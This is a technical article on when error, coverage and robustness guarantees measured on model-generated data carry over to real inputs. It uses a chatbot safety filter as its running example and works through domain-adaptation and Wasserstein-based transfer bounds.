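# When guarantees earned on model-generated data hold on the real distribution

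## What is guaranteed, and where generated data enter

Generated data are examples that a model produces rather than ones people collect from the world. Practitioners also call them synthetic data, and call the model the generator. Developers use generated data because real examples are often scarce, expensive to label or too private to share. In *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, Zhang (2026) lists training, evaluation and system iteration as uses for data written by large language models, and notes that researchers have worked mostly on how to generate such data and much less on its quality. A system built with generated data still has to work on the real distribution, meaning the inputs it receives in use and their correct outputs.

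Suppose a company sells a safety filter that reads each request to a chatbot and blocks the harmful ones. The company has a language model write 10,000 test requests, each labeled "harmful" or "harmless", and finds that the filter gets 10 of them wrong. It then advertises a failure rate of 0.1% in use. That figure is right only if the labels are correct and the generated requests resemble what customers send, at least in the respects that cause the filter to fail. The company also needs enough test cases, but this requirement is easier to meet. Ten failures in 10,000 independent draws give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. Another 90,000 generated requests would narrow the interval around the failure rate for generated requests, which may differ from the rate for customers' requests.

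The source of the test cases can change a reported rate substantially. *NodeSyn* (2026), a paper on generating socially realistic test queries, compared self-harm queries from three sources, using separate safety classifiers to judge each query-response pair. One classifier flagged 0.07% of pairs with human-written queries, 0.19% with queries from a generic generator, and 0.56% with NodeSyn's own queries. Another flagged 0.60%, 0.56% and 1.44%, respectively, so pairs with generic generated queries were flagged slightly less often than those with human ones. These flag rates are not error rates, because a flagged pair may well be unsafe, and the NodeSyn queries are designed to draw out unsafe responses. Interpreting a flag rate still requires knowing where the queries came from.

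### Four kinds of claim

"The filter is safe" can stand for several different statements, and the real distribution figures in only some of them.

A per-input certificate proves that a classifier g gives the same answer for every input within a stated radius r of a given input x, so g(x + δ) = g(x) whenever the size of δ is less than r. This statement does not refer to any distribution, real or generated. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves such a result for classifiers that vote over many noisy copies of an input, and the theorem holds however the developer trained the underlying classifier. The certificate does not guarantee that the answer is correct or that most real inputs will get a useful radius.

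A population claim concerns a rate or an average over a whole distribution. Write P for the real distribution, h for the filter, X for an input and Y for its correct label. The failure rate in use is then P(h(X) ≠ Y). The company's 0.1% is a claim about this rate, but the company has measured the rate only under Q, the distribution of its generated cases. A claim about the share of inputs that receive certificates is also a population claim. Cohen and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for changes of size below 0.5. Their classifier labelled 49% of 500 test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, so the figure applies to other images only if those 500 represent them.

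With a coverage guarantee, the system returns a set of possible answers, C(X), that contains the true one with at least a chosen probability: P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α. For the filter, the set might be "harmful", "harmless", or both when it cannot decide. The guarantee usually comes from conformal prediction, which uses a batch of labelled examples to set the size of the answer sets. The real distribution matters because the standard theorem, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) presents it, requires the labelled examples and the new case to be drawn independently from the same distribution. When they are not, coverage can fall far below the chosen level, as it did over a long stretch for 90% intervals in a test on drifting data in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022). The probability is also an average over inputs,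 so a system can meet a 90% guarantee overall while missing the true answer far more often on some kinds of request.

An empirical result, such as a passed test suite, records what happened on particular cases. Cohen and colleagues make this point about defences against adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. When a defence has no proof behind it, testers can conclude only that a specific attack failed to break it. Stronger attacks later broke many such defences. Using a pass to predict performance on the real distribution turns the empirical result into a population claim, which needs to be supported as one.

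### Three places where generated data enter

Developers can use generated data for training, calibration and testing. Training determines what the system learns. In calibration, which follows training, the developer chooses a setting, typically a threshold. The filter gives each request a score and blocks those that score above the threshold. Testing changes nothing in the system and produces the number that goes into the claim.

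Calibration gets less attention than the other two, although calibration errors affect users directly. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a guardrail's calibration by its operating point, which consists of the false-positive rate (harmless inputs flagged) and the true-positive rate (harmful inputs caught) at a threshold that the developer has frozen. The paper divides the realised false-positive rate by the target rate, so a value of 1 is on target. Suppose the company sets the filter's threshold to block 1% of generated harmless requests, but real harmless requests score higher and 3% of them are above the threshold. The ratio is then 3, and customers see three times as many wrongful blocks as the company intended, even though what the filter learned has not changed.

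Choosing among saved versions of a model also belongs with calibration, since it fixes a setting from data. *Fence* (2026), a system for producing small specialised guardrail models, trained each model on generated examples and then used a generated validation set to pick which version to keep.

The table pairs each of the four claims with each of the three stages where generated data can enter. Each cell assumes that generated data enter only at its stage and that the other stages use fresh real data.

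| Claim | Generated training data | Generated calibration data | Generated test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-input certificate | Holds at any real input; the answer may be wrong or the radius small | Holds; the chosen settings may suit real inputs badly | Holds at the generated inputs tested, and at no others |
| Population claim | Holds if real tests support it | Holds if real tests support it; the threshold may be poor | Holds for the generator; needs a link to the real distribution |
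| Coverage guarantee | Holds | No longer follows without a correction | Still holds; the measured coverage describes generated inputs |
| Empirical result | True of the real cases tested | True of the real cases tested | True of the generated cases tested |

*Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) states that the validity of conformal prediction does not depend on the underlying model, so the coverage guarantee holds even when the model was trained on generated data. A model trained on poor generated data will tend to give large, unhelpful answer sets, but they will still contain the true answer as often as the developer promised.

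### Why real testing makes generated training the easier case

Once training and calibration are over, the filter is a fixed function. If real requests are drawn independently, it fails on each one with probability equal to its real failure rate, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. This calculation doesn't depend on where the training data came from, and any harm from poor training data would show up as failures on these requests. If the filter handles 2,995 such requests without a failure, the company can state with 95% confidence that the real failure rate is below 0.1%.

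Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017), in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, gave this arrangement its current name, "Train on Synthetic, Test on Real". They wanted to share intensive-care records without exposing patients, so they trained a generator on real records and a classifier on the generator's output. They split the real data before any training and kept the test set from the generator. Otherwise, copies of test cases could leak into the generated training set and inflate the score.

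Hyland and colleagues also tried the reverse, training on real data and testing on generated data. On handwritten digits, a network trained and tested on real images reached 99.1% accuracy. Training on generated digits and testing on real ones gave 97.5%, and the reverse gave 98.8%. They preferred to test on real data because of mode collapse, a fault in which a generator produces only a few kinds of example. A classifier trained on real data handles those few kinds easily, so its score on generated data stays high even though the other kinds are missing. *Quantifying Quality of Class-Conditional Generative Models in Time-Series Domain* (2022) notes that training on generated data and testing on real data shows when a generator covers only part of the real distribution, but not when it also produces examples unlike anything real. A classifier can train on those examples and still do well.

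Two recent cases follow the easier pattern. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested attack detectors on real network traffic and scored them by F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. A detector trained on generated traffic scored 0.96, against 0.97 for one trained on real traffic. A detector trained on a mixture of the two scored 0.87, which the paper attributes to the mixture favouring the majority class. Testing on real traffic revealed this drop, which would have been hard to predict from the two kinds of training data.

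*ATBench* (2026) reports that a small language model fine-tuned on 2,000 generated records of AI agents at work became better at judging safety in R-Judge, a benchmark built from real agent interactions. This is good evidence that the model learned more than quirks of the generator. Estimating a particular product's failure rate would still require records from that product's own use, since the benchmark's real records can differ from those a given customer's agents produce.

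### Generated inputs and generated labels

A test case consists of an input x and a label y, and a generator can get either one wrong. The probability of a test case is the product of P(x), how common the input is, and P(y | x), the probability that y is the correct label for that input. A generator gets P(x) wrong if it writes only blunt, well-spelled requests. It gets P(y | x) wrong if it is meant to produce a harmful request but produces a harmless one and labels it "harmful".

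Wrong labels can invalidate the company's claim even if every request is perfectly realistic. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 labels are wrong, and the filter disagrees with the labels on 0.1% of cases. With two possible labels, the filter can be right on a mislabelled case only by disagreeing with the label. It disagrees on only 10 cases in total, so it must be wrong on at least 90 of the 100 mislabelled ones, and its true failure rate is between 0.9% and 1.1%. The filter is quite likely to agree with wrong labels when the same generator produced both the training set and the test set, because it will have learned the generator's mistakes.

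Benchmark builders are familiar with this risk. *SR-Eval* (2025), a benchmark of programming tasks whose requirements change step by step, uses language models to write both the instructions and the test cases. It lists incorrect instructions and test cases among its threats to validity, and adds extra checks and a user study in response. Hyland and colleagues instead took labels from the real data and asked the generator for an example to match each one, so the labels are correct only to the extent that the generated examples match them.

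Theory often assumes that real and generated data follow the same labelling rule. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, make this assumption while letting the inputs differ between the two distributions. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, require for their main bound that each class make up the same share of real and generated data. This condition concerns how common the labels are and doesn't ensure that each label is correct. Anyone who applies such results to data that a language model both wrote and labelled has to check the label assumption separately.

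### Measuring the gap between the distributions

Suppose the labels are correct and the generated data differ from the real data only in their inputs. Four notions describe how the generated distribution Q relates to the real distribution P. We can compute all four in a small example with three kinds of requests, where requests of the same kind are interchangeable.

| Kind of request | Generated share, Q | Real share, P | Density ratio, P/Q | Filter's failure rate |
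|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 90% | 80% | 0.89 | 0% |
| Slang | 10% | 15% | 1.5 | 1% |
| Mixed languages | 0% | 5% | not defined | unknown |

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives nonzero probability. In this example, the generator's support, the set of x with Q(x) > 0, contains plain English and slang. The uncovered region is the set of real inputs outside that support, which here are the mixed-language requests.

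The density ratio w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) is how many times more likely an input x is in reality than under the generator. For continuous inputs, P and Q are probability densities. On generated requests, the filter fails 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% of the time, which is the advertised figure. On real requests, slang contributes 0.15 × 1% = 0.15%, which is the generated rate multiplied by slang's density ratio of 1.5. Mixed-language requests add between 0 and 5 percentage points, so the real failure rate is between 0.15% and 5.15%. Generated tests cannot narrow that range because they include no mixed-language requests.

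Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event: TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A. For countable outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the outcomes' probabilities (Gibbs and Su, 2002, *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*). In the example, the distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10. The event "slang or mixed languages" attains this maximum, with probability 20% in reality and 10% under the generator.

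The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. It is W(P, Q) = inf E[d(X, X′)], where X follows P, X′ follows Q, d is a chosen distance between inputs, and the infimum is over all ways of pairing X with X′. For example, if plain English is at 0 on a line, slang at 1 and mixed languages at 2, moving 0.10 of the probability from 0 to 1 and then 0.05 from 1 to 2 turns Q into P, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. If mixed languages were at 11 instead, the Wasserstein distance would rise to 0.60, while the total variation distance would stay at 0.10.

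Gibbs and Su also describe total variation in terms of pairs, which shows how it differs from Wasserstein distance. If each real input is matched with a generated one as well as possible, total variation distance is the share of pairs that are not identical, and Wasserstein distance is the average gap within a pair.

The total variation distance can therefore be at its maximum of 1 while the Wasserstein distance is close to zero. If the generator always produces 0 and the real value is always 0.01, no pair is ever identical, so the total variation distance is 1. Every pair is 0.01 apart, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.01. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) does the same calculation for points at 0 and 10 and gets a Wasserstein distance of 10. The total variation distance is still 1, as it is for any two distinct points. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein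 GAN*, used a similar example with two parallel lines to argue for the Wasserstein distance. As one line moves towards the other, the Wasserstein distance shrinks to zero along with the gap, but the total variation distance stays at 1 until the lines coincide.

Image generators can come close to this situation. Sehwag and colleagues found that a simple four-layer network could tell generated images from real ones with nearly 100% accuracy for every generator they selected. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the real and generated distributions. Accuracy near 100% therefore means that TV is near 1, even if the images look convincing to a person.

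A small Wasserstein distance is also no guarantee by itself. A filter that switches its answer between 0 and 0.01 can be right on every generated input and wrong on every real one. Ruling out such a filter requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how fast its score can change between nearby inputs. Some of the transfer bounds that carry an error rate from generated to real data assume such a limit.

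## Proofs that carry a guarantee from generated to real data

A transfer bound limits a system's error rate on real inputs in terms of its error rate on generated ones. The company selling the safety filter could use such a bound to turn its measured 0.1% into a claim about customers' requests, provided it also knew how far apart the two distributions are. Most transfer bounds come from research on domain adaptation, where a classifier is trained on one distribution and used on another. That research usually compares two real collections, such as the email of two users, but the theorems hold for any pair of distributions, including a generator's output and real traffic.

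Write err_P(h) for the filter's failure rate on real inputs and err_Q(h) for its failure rate on generated ones. The simplest bound uses total variation distance. If real and generated data follow the same labelling rule, the inputs on which h fails form a single event, and the probabilities of any event under P and Q differ by at most TV(P, Q). Therefore

err_P(h) ≤ err_Q(h) + TV(P, Q).

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) begins with a bound of this type and gives two reasons to replace it. Nobody can estimate total variation distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. The distance is also the largest gap in probability over all events, including many that could not be the error set of any classifier the developer would consider.

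### Comparing only the errors a classifier can make

Their replacement starts from H, the class of classifiers among which the developer chooses, for example all linear classifiers on word counts. Take any two classifiers h and h′ in H and compare how often they disagree on real inputs with how often they disagree on generated ones. The HΔH divergence (read "H-delta-H") is twice the largest such gap:

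d(P, Q) = 2 max |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|, over all pairs h, h′ in H.

The main bound is then

err_P(h) ≤ err_Q(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ,

where λ is the smallest value of err_P + err_Q that any single classifier in H achieves.

Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. When h is wrong on a real input, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so err_P(h) ≤ err_P(h*) + P(h ≠ h*). The definition of the divergence gives P(h ≠ h*) ≤ Q(h ≠ h*) + ½ d(P, Q). If h and h* disagree on a generated input, at least one of them is wrong, so Q(h ≠ h*) ≤ err_Q(h) + err_Q(h*). Combining these three inequalities gives the bound, since err_P(h*) + err_Q(h*) = λ.

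The term λ measures label mismatch relative to the class H. It is small when one classifier in H does well on both distributions, and large when none does. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, construct a case in which everything except λ looks favourable. In this case, 100 real and 100 generated inputs alternate along a line, starting with a real one. Every real input is harmful and every generated input is harmless. The classifiers in H are thresholds, which flag everything below some cut-off.

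Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and because the inputs alternate, an interval contains at most one more input of one type than of the other. Half the divergence is therefore 0.01. A threshold that flags nothing has an error rate of 0 on the generated inputs and 1 on the real ones. The best joint classifier flags only the lowest real input, which leaves 99 real errors, so λ = 0.99. The bound is 0 + 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, which equals the real error rate. No input occurs in both sets, so a single labelling rule covers them all, and assuming a shared rule does not rule out this failure.

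Unlabelled real data cannot reveal this problem. If the 100 real inputs were all harmless instead, λ would be zero and the same threshold would be perfect, but a developer with labelled generated data and unlabelled real data could not tell the two cases apart. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that estimating λ takes labelled real data, and that a developer with enough of it would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. They judged λ negligible in their experiments on product reviews, which is reasonable when words such as "waste" and "brilliant" mean much the same in every review. That assumption is less safe for generated labels, because a language model can consistently apply a different definition of "harmful" across an entire dataset.

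Even when λ is zero, the divergence term is often too large for the bound to be useful. Suppose the company trains a detector to tell real requests from generated ones, and the detector errs on 5% of each. It then labels as generated 95% of requests from Q and 5% of requests from P. If H contains two classifiers that disagree on exactly the requests the detector labels as generated, half the divergence is at least 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. At best, the bound then guarantees that the company's filter fails on no more than 90.1% of real requests.

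Detectors of this quality are easy to build for images. Sehwag and colleagues tested detectors on images from DDPM, a diffusion model that generates an image by removing noise step by step. A two-layer network reached 59.1% accuracy and the much larger ResNet-18 reached 98.3%, which correspond to gaps of 0.18 and 0.97. The divergence term can therefore be modest for a very simple class of classifiers, but λ is then likely to grow because those classifiers may do badly on both distributions. A ResNet-18 trained only on DDPM images still labelled 94.8% of real test images correctly, so in such a case the bound is valid but far above the true error.

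The developer also has to estimate the divergence from m unlabelled inputs of each type, which adds 4√((2v log 2m + log(2/δ))/m) to the total, where 1 − δ is the confidence level and v is the VC dimension of H. The VC dimension measures the richness of H by the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way. Ben-David and colleagues used linear classifiers on 1,600 word features, for which v = 1,601. At 95% confidence, the extra term is 0.86 with a million inputs of each type and still about 0.10 with 100 million.

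They did not expect the bound to give meaningful numbers on their data, so they used it to compare sources. Their task was to classify clothing reviews as positive or negative with the help of reviews of other products. The estimated distance alone was well above ½ for books and DVDs, which made the bound vacuous, but more distant product types did give higher error. A developer could use the distance in the same way to choose between two generators.

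Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extend the approach from counting errors to other losses, such as squared error in regression. Their discrepancy distance is the largest gap, over pairs of functions in H, between the average loss of one measured against the other under P and under Q. For simple right-or-wrong errors it equals half the HΔH divergence. Their bound replaces λ with a different comparison. Let h_P be the best classifier in H for real data and h_Q the best for generated data. Then

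err_P(h) ≤ err_P(h_P) + Q(h ≠ h_Q) + disc(P, Q) + Q(h_Q ≠ h_P).

Neither bound is always better. If H contains only one classifier and its error is the same on both distributions, the earlier bound gives three times that error plus the discrepancy, while this one gives the error once plus the discrepancy. Both bounds simplify when the true labelling rule is the same for real and generated data and H contains it, which means that the developer's class includes a perfect classifier. The inputs on which h fails then form one of the disagreement sets that the discrepancy already covers, so the real and generated error rates differ by at most disc(P, Q), which is the simplest additive guarantee.

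### Rare failures and the density ratio

Additive bounds are poorly suited to claims about rare failures. A bound of the form err_Q(h) + D cannot support a failure rate of 0.1% unless D is at most 0.1%. Suppose a filter fails on one real request in a thousand, always on a kind of request that the generator never writes. The error on generated data is then zero, and the total variation distance can be as small as 0.1%. In that case the additive bound is exact, so tightening it requires a further assumption.

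A total variation distance of 0.1% is also a very strict requirement, because even the best possible detector, shown equal numbers of real and generated requests, would be right only 50.05% of the time. Measuring one detector's accuracy to within 0.05 percentage points takes nearly 4 million test inputs, and a better detector might still exist.

A bound that multiplies the generated error avoids part of this problem. Assume again that real and generated data share a labelling rule, and let e(x) be the probability that h is wrong on input x. The real error is the sum of P(x)e(x) over all inputs. Split the sum into the inputs that the generator can produce and the uncovered region U that it cannot. On covered inputs, P(x) = w(x)Q(x), where w is the density ratio. If w(x) is never more than C there, the covered part is at most C times the sum of Q(x)e(x), which is C · err_Q(h). On the uncovered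 region nothing limits e(x) except that it cannot exceed 1. Therefore

err_P(h) ≤ C · err_Q(h) + P(U).

With C = 5, a generated error of 0.1% and an uncovered region with real probability 0.3%, the real error is at most 5 × 0.1% + 0.3% = 0.8%. Two distributions that meet these conditions can have a total variation distance of about 0.80, in which case the additive bound allows a real error of 80.1%. The multiplicative bound is tighter because it allows the distributions to differ greatly on inputs the filter handles correctly. It still adds the real probability of the uncovered region, so that region has to be rarer than the failures the company wants to rule out.

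Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, prove a more general result for weighted votes among many classifiers. For a single fixed classifier, it reduces to

err_P(h) ≤ β_q · err_Q(h)^(1 − 1/q) + P(U), where β_q = (E_Q[w^q])^(1/q).

The proof uses Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product by separate averages of its factors. As q grows without limit, β_q becomes the largest density ratio and the exponent becomes 1, which recovers the bound with C. A smaller q allows the ratio to be unbounded as long as its q-th power has a finite average, but it makes the bound much looser when failures are rare. At q = 2, the bound depends on the square root of the generated error. If β₂ = 2, a generated error of 0.1% gives a bound of 2 × √0.001 ≈ 6.3%, before adding the term for the uncovered region.

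Germain and colleagues define the ratio on pairs of an input and a label, so their version does not need generated and real data to share a labelling rule. If the generator always labels a certain request "harmless" and the correct label is "harmful", the correct pair lies outside the generator's support and counts as uncovered. Such mismatches increase P(U), which the developer cannot measure without real labels.

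Developers can also loosen the condition by treating inputs with a very high density ratio as if they were uncovered. For any threshold N,

err_P(h) ≤ N · err_Q(h) + P(w(X) > N),

where the last term includes the region that the generator never reaches. A generator can then miss some inputs almost entirely, as long as they are rare in reality. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) analyses a closely related tail quantity, the coverage profile, for language models trained to predict the next token. (Coverage here has nothing to do with the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction.) The paper proves that this training implicitly improves coverage, and that coverage can generalise faster than cross-entropy, the average log loss that the training minimises. Its guarantee avoids cross-entropy's dependence on the length of the text and converges faster as N increases.

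This is encouraging for language models as generators, because the tail of the density ratio is what weakens the guarantee. However, the model inherits the coverage of its training corpus. If customers' requests are unlike that corpus, or a prompt steers the model towards a narrow style, the theorem does not limit P(w(X) > N) for the customers' requests. Odunlami and colleagues show that learning rates also carry over when the density ratio is bounded, but they add that developers can hardly ever verify that condition in realistic settings.

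### Robustness and the Wasserstein distance

Bounds based on density ratios fail when generated inputs are close to real ones but never identical. A bound based on the Wasserstein distance can still apply, if the claim concerns robustness and not just correctness. Sehwag and colleagues define the average robustness of a classifier as the expected distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong. For an input x with label y, write

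ρ_y(x) = inf { d(x, x′) : h(x′) ≠ y }.

If h already misclassifies x, this distance is zero. The average robustness Rob(h, P) is the mean of ρ_Y(X) over real inputs and labels.

The theorem compares inputs within each class. Its conditional Wasserstein distance, cwd(P, Q), is the Wasserstein distance between real and generated inputs with the same label, averaged over labels. Provided each label has the same share of real and generated data,

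|Rob(h, P) − Rob(h, Q)| ≤ cwd(P, Q) for every classifier h.

The proof uses the fact that ρ_y is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that moving an input changes ρ_y by no more than the distance moved. To see why, note that for any inputs x and u and any point x′ that h does not label y, the triangle inequality gives d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, u) + d(u, x′). Choosing x′ as close to u as possible gives ρ_y(x) ≤ d(x, u) + ρ_y(u). We then pair each real input X with a generated input U of the same label, using the pairing with the smallest average distance. Averaging ρ_y(X) ≤ ρ_y(U) + d(X, U) over pairs and then over labels gives Rob(h, P) ≤ Rob(h, Q) + cwd(P, Q). Swapping P and Q gives the bound in the other direction.

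The theorem does not require the classifier to be smooth. For example, the earlier filter switches its answer between the generated value 0 and the real value 0.01. Its robustness is at most 0.01 on generated inputs and zero on real ones, and these differ by no more than the Wasserstein distance of 0.01, as the theorem requires. Measuring robustness would have shown a developer how small the margin was, a danger that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

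No tighter bound holds for every classifier. Moving each input in any distribution part of the way towards its nearest misclassified point lowers the average robustness by exactly the average distance moved, which is also the conditional Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions. Sehwag and colleagues leave open whether some learning algorithm produces classifiers for which a better bound holds on average.

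The condition on class shares is easy to break. If half of the company's generated requests are harmful but only 1% of real ones are, the company has to know the real shares and reweight its generated results to match them before it applies the theorem.

Developers usually report the share of inputs that are robust at some fixed radius, not an average distance, but the same pairing gives a bound for that too. If a generated input is robust at radius r + t and its real partner lies less than t away, the real input is robust at radius r. The exceptions are pairs that are at least t apart. By Markov's inequality, their share is at most cwd(P, Q)/t, because a larger share would push the average distance above cwd(P, Q). Hence

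(share robust at r on real data) ≥ (share robust at r + t on generated data) − cwd(P, Q)/t.

Suppose 80% of generated inputs are robust at radius 1.0 and the conditional Wasserstein distance is 0.05. With t = 0.5, at least 80% − 0.05/0.5 = 70% of real inputs are robust at radius 0.5. Setting t = 1.0 leaves no robustness radius, but the classifier still labels at least 80% − 0.05/1.0 = 75% of real inputs correctly. The developer can use certified accuracy at radius 1.0 on generated inputs as the 80% figure, since a certificate proves robustness at its radius.

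A bound on the average squared distance gives a stronger result. The Wasserstein-2 distance is the square root of the smallest average squared distance between paired inputs. If it is 0.05 when inputs are paired only within classes, the subtracted term in the example falls from 0.05/0.5 = 10% to (0.05/0.5)² = 1%, so at least 79% of real inputs are robust at radius 0.5. It is still hard to guarantee that failures are rare with either distance. To keep the subtracted term below 0.1% at t = 0.5, the company would need an ordinary Wasserstein distance below 0.0005. Nearly all of its generated inputs would also have to be robust at the larger radius.

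### Training on a mixture of real and generated data

Many developers add generated examples to real training data. Sehwag and colleagues prove that if a share p of the mixture is real, average robustness on the mixture differs from average robustness on real data by at most (1 − p) · cwd(P, Q). With 50,000 real images and 10 million generated ones, p is about 0.5%, so including the real images barely tightens the bound.

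Other results concern which mixture of real and generated data gives the lowest real error. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that minimises a weighted sum of the errors on the two training sets, and they derive the weight that minimises their bound. More weight on the real examples increases the sampling error, because they are scarce, but more weight on the generated examples increases the contribution of the divergence and λ. Once there are enough real examples, the best weight on generated data is zero. For 1,600 word features and a total divergence of 0.715, this takes about 3,130 real examples, beyond which giving generated data any weight would loosen the bound, even if the supply were unlimited.

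Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, find that an intermediate amount of generated data is best. They start with kernel ridge regression, a method that fits smooth functions to data, and treat the generated data as a pull towards the function that the generator has learned. If the pull is weak, noise in the few real examples distorts the fit. If it is strong, the fit copies the generator's mistakes. The bound on test error is therefore U-shaped in the strength of the pull. The best number of generated examples increases with the noise in the real labels and decreases with the generator's inaccuracy. It also grows more slowly than the number N of real examples, in proportion to N^((12r+1)/(16r+1)), where r ≥ ½ describes how smooth the functions are. That exponent lies between 0.75 and 0.78, so with ten times as many real examples, the best number of generated examples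 is only about six times as large.

Their general theorem gives generated data a weight λ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the λ above) and bounds the expected real loss, up to constants, by

R* + λ ξ W₂(P, Q) + (1 − λ) L^(2k/(k+2)) Δ^(2/(k+2)).

L limits how fast a model's output can change between nearby inputs, k is roughly the number of dimensions in which real data vary, and ξ is a further factor from the proof. Δ combines R*, W₂ and a term that shrinks as 1/N. R* is the best loss that any available model achieves on real data, and W₂ is the Wasserstein-2 distance. As the share of generated data grows, the W₂ term rises and the 1/N term tends to fall, which produces another U-shape. If the real and generated distributions are identical, the best choice is λ = 1, which means using as much generated data as possible.

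The theorem requires every model in the class to obey the same limit L, and the loss to be smooth and strongly convex. It also applies only when N is large enough and R* and W₂ are small enough. It leaves constants unspecified, so a developer can't calculate an error rate from it. The third term also shrinks slowly as real data is added. With k = 18 the exponent is 0.1, so ten times as much real data reduces the term by at most 21%. Shidani and colleagues did observe the predicted U-shape on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and on brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. The theory is therefore more useful as a reason to tune the mixing ratio on real validation data than as a way to calculate the ratio.

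Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data*, study image classification with a handful of real examples per class. They divide the input space into K regions and measure distances between the model's outputs rather than between images. They bound the real loss by the loss on generated data, plus the average difference between the model's outputs on real and generated examples in the same region, plus the amount its outputs vary within each region. Further terms correct for sampling error and for regions with unequal shares of the two datasets. The generated images can therefore look quite different from real ones, as long as the model's outputs on both are similar.

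This idea suits modern networks, which may ignore the traces that distinguish generated images from real ones, but it depends more on the labels. A model that gives every input the same output produces identical outputs on any two distributions, yet its loss can still be much higher on real data than on generated data if the labels differ. The bound excludes this case by assuming that similar outputs lead to similar losses, which is true only when the labels agree.

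Sampling error also dominates at the sample sizes Nguyen and colleagues have in mind. For a loss between 0 and 1, with 160 real examples, 10 regions and 95% confidence, the sampling term is 0.35 even with unlimited generated data. They acknowledge that the bound is loose when K is large or when there is only one real example, and they use it mainly to design a training objective that keeps outputs on real and generated examples close together.

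### What samples can establish about the distances

Each of the main bounds asks the developer to supply a number about the real distribution.

| Bound | Assumption about labels | Number to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Same labelling rule | Total variation distance |
| Ben-David and colleagues | One classifier in the class does well on both distributions | HΔH divergence, and λ |
| Density ratio | Same labelling rule | Largest ratio C, and the uncovered probability |
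| Conditional Wasserstein | Each label equally common in both | Wasserstein distance within each class |

A guarantee requires an upper limit on each number, but samples mostly provide lower limits. For example, training a detector gives a lower limit on the HΔH divergence. An upper limit would require finding the best detector in the class, which Ben-David and colleagues note is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers.

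The Wasserstein distance has a different problem, which is that the obvious estimate of it is far too high in many dimensions. That estimate takes a sample from each distribution and finds the best pairing between the two samples, but a finite sample leaves most of the space empty. In d dimensions, balls of radius s around n sample points fill a volume at most proportional to n·s^d, so they can reach most of the distribution only if s is at least of the order of n^(−1/d). The estimate is typically that large even when both samples come from the same distribution and the true distance is zero. Halving this error takes 2^d times as many samples, which is about 1,000 times as many in 10 dimensions and about a million times as many in 20.

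For images, the estimate is always at least the average distance from a generated image to its nearest real image. Sehwag and colleagues measured this average in pixel space for seven generators of CIFAR-10 images and got a narrow range of values, from 8.96 to 10.10. The values did not predict which generator's images were most useful for robust training, and the generator with the smallest value ranked fourth.

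Sehwag and colleagues therefore proposed a substitute called ARC, which also relies on a detector. The detector's robust accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly however an adversary changes each one by up to ε. At ε = 0 a good detector is nearly perfect, and as ε grows its accuracy falls to 50%. ARC is the area between the 50% line and the curve of robust accuracy plotted against ε, using the best possible detector at each ε.

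ARC gives a lower bound on the Wasserstein distance, cwd(P, Q) ≥ 4 · ARC(P, Q), provided the classes are equally common in both distributions. The proof pairs real and generated images as before. If the two images in a pair are at most 2ε apart, the adversary can move both to their midpoint, where no detector can tell them apart, so the best robust accuracy is at most ½ + ½ Pr(d(X, U) > 2ε). Integrating the excess over ½ across all values of ε gives at most one quarter of the average distance within pairs. In the example with a generated value of 0 and a real value of 0.01, a detector is perfect until ε reaches 0.005, so ARC is ½ × 0.005 = 0.0025, exactly a quarter of the distance.

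A developer can use the inequality to reject a generator but not to certify one. If the guarantee needs a distance of at most 0.05, any ARC above 0.0125 rules the generator out. A lower ARC doesn't show that the generator meets the requirement, because the distance may be much greater than four times ARC. The measured score is also only an estimate. It will be too low if training fails to find the best detector, and too high if the attack misses the most damaging changes. Even so, ARC ranked the seven generators in exactly the same order as robust accuracy on real images did, with scores from 0.06 for DDPM to 1.55 for the worst generator.

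A developer can get an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance when each generated example comes paired with a real one. This happens when the generator edits real inputs without changing their correct labels, for instance by altering patients' scans to protect their privacy. The average size of the edits is then at least as large as the conditional Wasserstein distance, and the developer can estimate that average from a moderate sample, however many dimensions the data have. A generator that creates examples from scratch provides no such pairing.

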